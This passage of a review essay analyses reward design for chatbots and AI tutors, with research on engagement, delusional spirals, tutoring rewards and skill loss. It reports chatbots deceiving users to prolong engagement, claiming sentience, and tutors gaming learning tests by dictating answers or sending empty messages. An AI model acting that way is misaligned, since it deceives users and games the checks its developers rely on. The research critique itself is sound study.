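Suppose that 20% of users need support and that a user stays if the chance that they need it is at least 50%. The formula gives 0.25, so the chatbot misleads a quarter of the 80% who are fine. It then tells 40% of users that they need support, and half of those are fine. A user who gets this message can work out that it has a 50% chance of being true, which is just enough to make them stay. If the chatbot lied any more often, that chance would fall below 50% and the user would leave.

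In the model, a user who is fine gains *x* by leaving, a user who needs support gains 1 − *x* by staying, and a user who chooses wrongly gains nothing. Pahuja and colleagues find that users gain the same amount on average with the misleading chatbot as with none, and conclude that the deception increases engagement without making users worse off. In the example, the average gain is 0.4 in both cases.

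That comparison leaves out a chatbot that always tells the truth. With one, the 20% who need support would stay, everyone else would leave, and the average gain would be 0.5. The paper treats a truthful chatbot as if it had no effect on users, but in its own model a truthful message would change what they do. The chatbot's knowledge could have made users better off by 0.1, and the engagement reward eliminates that entire gain.

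The model also assumes that users know how often the chatbot lies. If users believed the chatbot completely, it could tell everyone that they needed support, everyone would stay, and the average gain would fall to 0.1. Real users are probably somewhere between these two cases.

Sceptical users fare better, because a higher *x* leaves less room for lying, and so do people with some idea of their own state of mind. If users' own feelings are right 80% of the time, the chatbot can mislead only about 6% of those who are fine. The paper's formula gives engagement of 10% in this case, but it must be at least 20%, because the 20% of users who need support all stay. The paper's assumptions imply 25%. This error doesn't change the conclusion that self-knowledge protects people, so this reward would do most harm to people who are unsure how they feel, who may be the most likely to look for emotional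 support.

### Heavy use, loneliness and romance

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be worse off in several ways, but it is hard to tell how much of this the chatbots cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

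People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the four weeks and socialized less with other people. They also used the chatbot more compulsively and were more emotionally dependent on it, which the researchers measured by asking whether people felt they needed it and were distressed when apart from it. These links held after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores.

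The researchers didn't assign people to spend more or less time with ChatGPT, though. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week may have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the slight drops in loneliness and socializing across all participants.

The researchers did assign the type of chatbot, and it affected how long people talked. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent. This doesn't show that making a chatbot more engaging is harmless or good for people, because the comparison holds time constant. The engaging voice increased the time people spent, which is one of the main ways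 it could do harm. The advantage of both voices also faded among people who talked the longest each day.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers to analyze more than 3 million real conversations without anyone having to read them. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. The heavy users who answered a survey were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. But the survey was voluntary, and people with the most troubled relationships with the chatbot may not have answered it.

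This concentration makes total time an especially poor reward. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day and the lightest 1.01, so a reward that added up minutes would give the heaviest user about 27 times as much weight as the lightest. Training would then favour whatever keeps the heaviest users talking. Williams and colleagues found that an assistant could learn to treat 2% of its users differently from the rest, and a reward based on time would encourage this.

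Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied extreme cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who showed signs of delusional thinking and who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. A language model labelled all 391,562 messages for 28 themes. Its labels matched the researchers' majority judgment 78% of the time.

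After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same.

The researchers say these topics could either cause long conversations or result from them. Their calculation adjusts for how far through the conversation each message came. If two messages both come halfway through, the one with more conversation left must belong to the longer conversation, so the result means little more than that romantic messages appear more often in long conversations. The 19 people also had to come forward, and nobody knows how many others had similar conversations without harm. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment showed that manipulative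 goodbyes made people stay, but we can't tell from these logs whether romance did. Among these users, a reward for length would still have favoured romance and claims of sentience, whatever their effect.

### When more engagement helps

People sometimes benefit from spending more time in a conversation. Some of Zo's users seemed to be practising their English, and Brinkman and Grudin suggest that a chatbot could be an endlessly patient language coach, in which case each extra exchange is practice. Imai and colleagues found that longer sessions went with better work when people were writing about earlier research. Companionship may also do some good. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. When people open an app for fun, they benefit simply by enjoying the time they spend on it.

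Teachers use the word "engagement" differently, usually to mean that students put effort into the subject, which need not involve talking to the tutor for longer. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutoring system meant to encourage this effort on 359 Dutch high-school students. The system chose among 20 sets of teaching instructions, such as one that guides the student step by step and one that asks the student to explain the topic back. It learned which set to use for each subject using an LLM judge that answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, including whether the student showed understanding. The researchers measured engagement by whether students went on to do practice exercises the same day.

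In conversations of at least five turns, students using the adaptive system needed about three fewer turns than those using the tutor's usual instructions, and the judge rated the teaching about as highly. A reward for length would have scored the adaptive system lower. The evidence is not strong, because the difference was within the noise when the researchers included shorter conversations. The five-turn cutoff also makes the difference in length hard to interpret, since the system may have affected which conversations reached five turns.

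The effect on practice was weaker still. When the system used the instructions it rated best, 19.1% of conversations led to exercises, compared with 19.6% for the usual tutor. When it varied its choice, the figure rose to 28.1%, but this could have been chance. The judge gave higher scores to conversations that led to practice (0.599 against 0.560), but this may be because keen students have better conversations and also do more practice.

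The study gives little support to the idea that an engaging tutor makes students practise more. Its measure of engagement is still a better one for a developer to copy than conversation length, because doing exercises takes effort from the student, and the chatbot can't produce that effort by asking one more question. Students also do the exercises outside the conversation, where the chatbot's attempts to keep them talking have less influence.

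### What developers say and what the law restricts

Moore and colleagues report that companies offering chatbots often say they do not optimize for the time people spend. Chai is an exception, and its paper states that engagement was the goal. A developer can also end up optimizing for engagement without rewarding time directly. Meta, for example, chose heart reactions as a reward partly because hearts predicted that users would come back. Rewarding other forms of approval could also raise engagement indirectly. To support a claim that it does not optimize for time, a company would have to say which rewards it uses and show that conversations didn't get longer when it trained on them.

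The pressure may grow, since these models are expensive to run. Brinkman and Grudin argue that assistants such as ChatGPT might benefit commercially from being more engaging, with friendlier personalities and longer relationships with users. They also warn that relationships attract abuse, and note that keeping Zo safe took enormous effort.

Moore and colleagues describe seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, addiction and suicide. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against flattering and delusional replies.

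The laws closest to this problem restrict what a chatbot does but not the reward used to train it. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar reminder for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

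A company could obey all of these rules and still train on conversation length. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than half an hour a day and would probably never have received a three-hour reminder. The European ban is broader, but it would be hard to apply to a message like "I want to say one more thing", which kept people talking less than a minute and a half longer than a polite farewell did. Any significant harm would have to come from many such messages over months, and a regulator looking at one conversation would not find it.

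## Can the reward measure what the user learned?

An assistant can complete a task, please the user and hold their attention without teaching them anything. Of the five candidate rewards, only the *learning gain* measures a change in what the user can do. It compares test results from before and after the conversation. A language model usually plays the student, as it plays the user in other training. It is hard to design a test that the tutor can help the student pass only by teaching.

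### The assistance dilemma

A tutor constantly has to decide how much help to give. A student who gets too little help gets stuck, while one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor does the work. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, credit the name for this problem to the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven. Explaining the method gets a student to the right answer quickly, while holding it back makes them build a solution from what they already know, which takes longer and may not succeed. Neither choice is always right, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *StudentSim* that direct correction suits a student who is stuck or keeps failing.

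Language models tend to give students the answer, and Macina and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the models' training text is full of questions followed directly by answers. Second, rewards for single replies favour immediate help over a question whose benefit comes several turns later. Scoring the whole conversation removes the second problem, but a reward for verified success would still be at its maximum when the student copies the tutor's answer.

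### Rewarding the next correct answer

One way to bring the student into the reward is to predict what they will do next. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a model that reads a tutoring conversation, estimates how well the student has mastered each skill involved and predicts whether their next answer will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. The score for a tutor's message was

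$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

where *y* is the predicted chance of a correct answer and *r* is GPT-4o's overall rating of the message as teaching, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the two counted equally. The researchers collected several possible messages for each point in a conversation, paired those whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO. This is still a score for a single reply, and it takes in only the student's next message.

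In one of their examples, a woman buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student forgets the cost and says she makes $60 on each dozen. GPT-4o told the student that a half dozen costs $25 and earns a profit of $5, then asked for the total profit. The predictor estimated a 59% chance that the student would answer correctly. The trained tutor instead asked how much 50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance was 84%. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave both messages full marks for teaching, so the messages would score about 0.80 and 0.92.

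Across the test conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The researchers found that the trained tutor scored higher mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. Smaller tasks can be good teaching, and the student in the example did need to work out the cost. But the tutor had already chosen that step, and a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. The easiest way to get a correct next answer is to ask an easy question, and only the teaching rating in the reward discourages this.

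Scarlatos and colleagues also used the predictor both to train the tutor and to produce their main result. As a check, two university students ranked the messages by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, and they preferred the trained tutor's. However, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 with each other and 0.08 with the predictor's, so their preference is weak support for the predictions. Scarlatos and colleagues call for tests with real students and for rewards based on assessments after the conversation.

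### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, moved the measurement to the end of the conversation. In their method, TutorRL, Llama-3.1-8B plays the student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model plays the tutor. They discuss a maths problem that the student can solve unaided in 1 to 60% of attempts. The student then tries the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. The reward is

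$$r=r_{\mathrm{sol}}+(r_{\mathrm{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

Here *r*_sol is the share of attempts that succeed. LLM judges check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was constructive. *r*_ped is 1 if they all accept the conversation. If any of them rejects it, *r*_ped is 0 and the reward falls by λ.

Suppose a student succeeds in 95% of attempts after one tutor states the answer, and in 50% after another gives hints. Without a penalty, the first tutor earns 0.95 and the second earns 0.5. With λ at 0.75, the first earns only 0.2. The table shows results for tutors trained with different penalties. The rise in the solve rate is in percentage points, compared with the student's attempts before the conversation.

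| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training on the student's success alone roughly tripled how often the tutor gave away the solution. A tutor instructed not to do this still did so indirectly, for example by asking "2+3=?" when the answer was the sum. The penalty worked, but results rise and fall for penalty values between 0.75 and 1.25, so a developer has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

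Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But the test can't distinguish a student who understands from one who copies a number from earlier in the conversation. Some of the 15 points lost between the smallest and largest penalties may therefore be due to less copying, which would be no loss to the student. The researchers acknowledge that measuring learning properly would take a later test of whether the student can apply the topic elsewhere.

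### A new problem, with the tutor's messages hidden

Macina and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TutorRL's, changed the test. Their method is called EDUARDO, and it measures learning in four steps:

1. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites each maths problem with new numbers or a new story, so that the same method still solves it. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and its variant asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. The researchers keep a variant only if Gemini, starting afresh, solves it and gets the expected answer.
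2. The student, again Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the variant 16 times without any help.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem, with at most 11 messages from the tutor. The tutor has neither the answer nor the variant.
4. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)". The student attempts the variant another 16 times, with only its own messages to refer to.

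A student who has copied down 53 gains nothing from it on the variant. Hiding the tutor's messages also prevents the student from following the tutor's worked solution. Only what the student wrote can help, as in an exam that allows a student's own notes but not the teacher's.

If the share of correct attempts rises from *p*_pre to *p*_post, the reward starts from the *normalized gain*, a measure that education researchers use for real classes:

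$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\mathrm{post}}-p_{\mathrm{pre}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{pre}}}$$

In the example above, the student solved the variant in 3 of its first 16 attempts. If it solves 9 of 16 after the conversation, the gain is 0.375 divided by 0.8125, or 46% of the possible improvement. On an easier problem, a student that goes from 10 correct attempts to 13 has a gain of 0.5, although only three more attempts succeeded. If the student does worse after the conversation, Δ is the difference between the two success rates, so going from 3 to 2 gives −0.06.

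An LLM judge then applies two *reward gates*, conditions a conversation must meet to earn a positive reward. The first is that everything the tutor says must be correct, which includes not approving a student's mistake. The second is that the tutor must not give away the solution. The judge votes three times on each gate, and a conversation that fails either one gets −0.2, however much the student gained. A tutor that produced a gain of 0.46 by giving away the method therefore gets a lower reward than one that taught nothing.

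The rules forbid the tutor from stating the answer before the student has, naming the key method before the student has tried something, or leaving the student with only arithmetic to do. This applies even when a hint is phrased as a question, so "what do you get when you factor out *x*?" counts as telling the student to factor out *x*. The question about dividing 50 by 2 might fail for the same reason. The tutor may still demonstrate the idea on a different example.

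Finally, long messages reduce a positive gain. Each message can use 150 tokens without a discount, and beyond that its weight falls:

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{t-150}{150}\right)^2}$$

A message of 300 tokens has a weight of 0.5. The overall discount averages these weights over tokens rather than over messages. Suppose a tutor sends one 300-token lecture and five 30-token messages. The lecture makes up two thirds of the text, so the discount is 0.67 and a gain of 0.46 falls to 0.31. Averaging over messages would have given 0.92, so a tutor could have reduced the penalty for a lecture by adding short remarks. The tutor's private reasoning, which the student never sees, has a separate budget of 512 tokens per turn.

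The discount applies only when the student has gained something, so an EDUARDO tutor gets no reward for being brief with a student who hasn't improved. In CToM, by contrast, the effort penalty also led the assistant to shorten failed conversations.

Even with these rules, the researchers found tutors exploiting the test during development. Some tutors told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, which put the answer in a message that the program wouldn't hide. The gate on correctness now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write. Other tutors sent empty messages and were rewarded for the gain that the student made by working alone.

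That second trick reveals a weakness in the measure. The first 16 attempts show how well the student does without preparation, but the later attempts come after the student has written several messages about a similar problem, which might help even without a tutor. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Subtracting what the student gains by working through the original problem alone would isolate the tutor's contribution, though it would require more simulated attempts.

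### The gain that didn't depend on teaching

To see which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method and with one part removed at a time. They tested each version on 494 new problems. Gemini rated the teaching from 1 to 5, and a separate scoring model compared the tutor's messages with what human tutors wrote at the same point in other conversations.

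| Training | Gain on the variant | Gave away the solution | Teaching rating | Scored above the human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | +0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | +0.24 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% |

The gains are almost identical, and the margin of error on each is about 0.04. Yet without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution almost twice as often. The simulated student did about equally well on the new problem whether it had solved the original problem itself or got the solution from the tutor.

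Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Their training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which compares 16 conversations about the same problem. If the conversations in which the tutor gives the solution earn as much on average as the others, training does not push the model toward or away from giving it, and the model keeps whatever habit it had. The new problem and the hidden messages removed most of the benefit of giving the solution, but only the gates penalized it.

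This explanation fits the results, although the experiment can't show what habit the small tutor started with. Before training, it gave away the solution in 17% of conversations, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space. It may therefore have learned to give away solutions during training rather than started with that habit. The starting point is clearer for a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave away the solution in 98% of conversations before training with the full method and 32% afterward.

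The row for visible messages is also unreliable. In that version, 27% of the tutor's messages were empty and 40% of conversations ended early because they ran out of space, which probably explains the low figure of 13%. The researchers trained each version only once and at one size, so the table indicates which behaviour each part affects but doesn't establish that every part is necessary.

The measured rate at which a tutor gives away the solution also depends on the judge. The model that TutorRL started from gave it away in 29% of conversations in TutorRL's own tests and in 93% in Macina and colleagues' later tests. The two projects used different judges and instructions, and the later one used a stricter definition that includes naming the method too soon. Developers can compare these rates only within a project.

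The simulated gain generally hardly separates good tutors from bad ones. In Macina and colleagues' tests, TutorRL's tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations and still produced a gain of 0.13, while every competent tutor they tested scored between 0.19 and 0.29. They consider the gain a weak way to rank tutors and use outside tests to judge quality.

### What the trained tutor does differently

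In one of those tests, the researchers classified messages that a 27-billion-parameter tutor wrote before and after training into 13 kinds of teaching move. The student in these conversations was a different model from the one used in training.

| Tutor's move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
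| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student's work | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates account for the tutor explaining less and supplying fewer answers. They don't directly account for it asking for justification more often, because it could have replaced its explanations with hints or analogies. The researchers suggest that it learned to ask for reasons because only the student's own messages count in the final test. When one student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic, the trained tutor asked for the key difference between them, while the untrained tutor explained the difference and told the student which option to choose.

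Macina and colleagues call this a discovery because the reward does not explicitly include asking for justification. But the tutor's instructions during training said that students remember best what they put into their own words, so training may have strengthened an existing suggestion. The tutor kept asking for reasons in tests without those instructions, so the change did become part of the model.

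Requests for independent work fell to 0.0% of the tutor's moves. A good teacher gradually withdraws help and lets the student try the next problem alone, but the benefit appears over several problems. EDUARDO's reward covers one problem and a test straight afterward, so the tutor got no reward for giving the student independent practice. The method can therefore train a tutor that rarely gives answers but never lets the student work alone, which could leave the student reliant on its questions.

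The outside tests mostly favoured the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor. With ordinary instructions, it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models at matching its support to the student, and it used less than half as much private reasoning as any of them. When the researchers put the marking criteria in the instructions, the other models improved a great deal and overtook the tutor at pressing students to reason carefully, scoring 0.79 to 0.92 against its 0.67. A good prompt can therefore produce much of this behaviour, and in some respects more of it, but training makes it the default, which matters for users who wouldn't know what to ask for.

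### How much can a simulated student show?

EDUARDO trained its tutor with only one simulated student. Macina and colleagues didn't tell this student to act confused, so its mistakes are ones the model really makes. They measured its starting ability before any conversation, so the tutor couldn't raise the gain by making the student look weak at first.

But nothing in the simulated student changes during the conversation. Its "learning" is the text it has written, which it can reread perfectly, so the reward can't measure whether a person would remember the method next week. Trials that test people later without the assistant can measure that. The researchers also note that language models don't have a child's limited working memory, emotions or misconceptions.

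The simulated student is also unusually willing to learn. It is told that a test is coming and that it should cooperate with the teacher, and it never gets bored with repeated questions or runs short of time. Real users may just want the answer, and an assistant that withheld it from them would be annoying rather than helpful. A developer who used this reward for a general assistant would first have to identify the conversations in which the user wants to learn.

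Two projects from 2026 tested how closely simulated students resemble real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats between tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems. At each point in a chat, a language model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the student's actual message. They tested some models that they had only prompted and others that they had also trained on other chats from the collection.

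GPT-4.1, using a prompt adapted from TutorRL's, made the same kind of move as the real student, such as answering a question or asking for information, about 50% of the time. A small model trained on real chats did so 68% of the time. The prompted models matched whether the student's answer was right or wrong in about 60% of cases, slightly more often than the trained models, but largely because both they and the students usually answered correctly.

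When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time, and the trained models did so 5 to 8% of the time. Even a model that had read a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation reached only 19%. Nobody could predict every mistake, because the same student might make a different one on another day, and the researchers don't know how high a score is possible. Still, a tutor's main job in these chats is to find out what the student has misunderstood. If a simulated student's misunderstandings are unlike a child's, the tutor may become good at correcting misunderstandings that children don't have.

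This study didn't test the student model exactly as EDUARDO used it. That model, Llama-3.1-8B, is weaker than GPT-4.1 and makes more mistakes, so it is probably a better practice partner than a strong model imitating a struggling student. But the study did test a version trained on real students' chats, and it reproduced only 5 to 7% of students' mistakes. A version without that training seems unlikely to do much better.

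Yang and colleagues try to improve the simulated student by training it on records of particular people. They first train a model on many learners' records to teach it common mistakes, then train a copy for each individual. They tested 60 copies, modelled on 30 chess players, 15 people learning English and 15 maths students. They scored each copy on *fidelity*, which is how well its responses match the person's own, and *responsiveness*, which is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance.

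| Simulated student | Chess: fidelity | Responsiveness | Maths: fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Trained on learners' records | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

In chess, the trained copies predicted a player's next move about twice as often as GPT-5.4 did. In maths, the subject of the other tutoring projects in this section, fidelity improved by only three points.

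A high responsiveness score doesn't show that the copy responds to guidance as the real person would. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance after the real person had made the mistake, so nobody knows whether that person would have understood it. The score counts only whether the copy reaches the correct answer. Real learners often misread or ignore advice, so a copy that follows it 91% of the time may be much easier to teach than the person it represents.

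The researchers then trained a tutor with a simulated chess player. The tutor comments on a bad move, the simulated player chooses again, and a chess program measures how much better the new move is. As in TutorRL, the student retries the same problem while it can still see the tutor's words, so a tutor could succeed by naming the best move. The simulated players corrected their mistake 99.6% of the time after guidance that explained the error and the correction, and 76% after guidance that only asked questions. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward for better moves by two other scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one that penalized incorrect descriptions of the board.

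Eight competitive players then rated the tutors without knowing which was which, giving 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor's training | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Suited to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulated student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to their simulated student. But the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student was trained without the extra scores for accuracy and teaching style, where the best tutor had its largest lead. On guidance, which had no extra score, the lead was about a quarter of a point. The researchers reply that they could build the extra scores only from their simulated student's internal workings, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show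 that a more realistic student produces a better tutor. To separate the effect of the student from that of the extra scores, they would have to train another tutor with their simulated student but without those scores.

The experts judged how good the advice was, but nobody measured whether players who received it played any better. The other projects in this section didn't test whether people learned from their tutors either. Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing tutors on real students before releasing them widely, since a tutor trained on unrealistic simulated students could make learning worse.

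## What happens to the user after the conversation ends?

The tutoring rewards test a simulated student right after the conversation. A real person may need the skill for years, and a reward for one conversation doesn't count what happens in that time.

Suppose someone needs a spreadsheet formula. The assistant can write it, or it can coach the user through writing it, which takes 15 minutes longer. The user can then do each similar task 3 minutes faster than by going back to the assistant. They make up the extra 15 minutes by the fifth later task and are 45 minutes ahead after 20. A reward based only on the chat would include the extra 15 minutes but none of the later savings, so training on it would favour writing the formula every time.

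Few people can be sure that they'll do the same kind of task 20 more times. A developer could allow for this by counting each later saving for a little less than the one before:

$$\text{Net benefit}=-15+\sum_{k=1}^{n}3\gamma^{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of later tasks and γ sets how quickly the savings lose value. Coaching breaks even on the fifth task if γ is 1 and on the eighth if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.8, coaching never breaks even, because the savings can't add up to more than 12 minutes. The same 15 minutes could be worthwhile for a bookkeeper but a waste of time for someone budgeting for a single wedding.

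*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm picks which pieces of information a person can consider before making a decision. It can pick the most informative ones, which the person may not yet know how to use, or ones that fit what the person already understands. Picking the most informative ones can make decisions worse until the person learns to use them. The algorithm picks them more often when it gives more weight to later decisions and when the person learns better.

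The spreadsheet example assumes that coaching saves 3 minutes a task. To find out how help affects what people can do later, researchers have to take the help away and test them.

### School maths with and without a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 high-school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the students were in Turkey and formed three groups. One group practised maths with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

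*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the results relative to the control group.

| Group | During practice | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | Most of the harm disappeared |

Students did better in practice with either chatbot than with a textbook. A developer who rewarded correct practice answers would therefore have chosen GPT Base over no chatbot, although its students did worse when they later worked without it. GPT Tutor's students did much better in practice but had no comparable lead afterwards. The researchers claim only that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm. Because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, the experiment can't show which safeguard mattered.

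Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, students copied its answers onto their practice sheets without understanding them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also found that how much students thought they had learned didn't match how well they did, so end-of-session ratings would probably not have exposed the problem.

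### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work also learned less with an assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of them had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. All of them were told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

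Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

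Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
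| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People using three of these patterns scored about as high as the group without AI, or higher. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn. Still, the table shows that a reward based on time would wrongly favour having the assistant write everything, which was 4.5 minutes faster than the pattern with the best quiz score.

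Ratings might not have helped either. Both groups said they had enjoyed the task, though people without AI thought they had learned more.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured whether people keep trying after losing their assistant. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, in which half practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the others practised alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could skip without penalty. The table shows results on these three problems, excluding people who failed the basic checks.

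| Experiment | People | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because the assistant had supplied the answers. The people left in the control group were therefore better at fractions than those left in the AI group. The second experiment replaced that rule with a short test before practice, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

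In the second experiment, 61% of the people with an AI assistant said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%. All the groups had done about equally well beforehand, but on only three easy problems, which may not have revealed differences between them. Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show cause.

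Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After getting answers in seconds, people may expect every problem to be quick, so working alone feels harder. They may also have had no chance to find out what they could do without help. The design probably made skipping more common than it would be at school or work, because pay didn't depend on correct answers. The test also came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI performed worse over a longer period.

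*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes a 2026 experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse afterwards. They may have asked because they were finding the puzzles difficult, but the result matches the pattern among people who took direct answers in the fractions experiment.

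### People who use AI and keep improving

Some people seem to use AI heavily without losing skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern of practice associated with using AI. For most users, a stronger pattern went with slower improvement, but not for those who had appeared on team lists for two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better in settings without AI.

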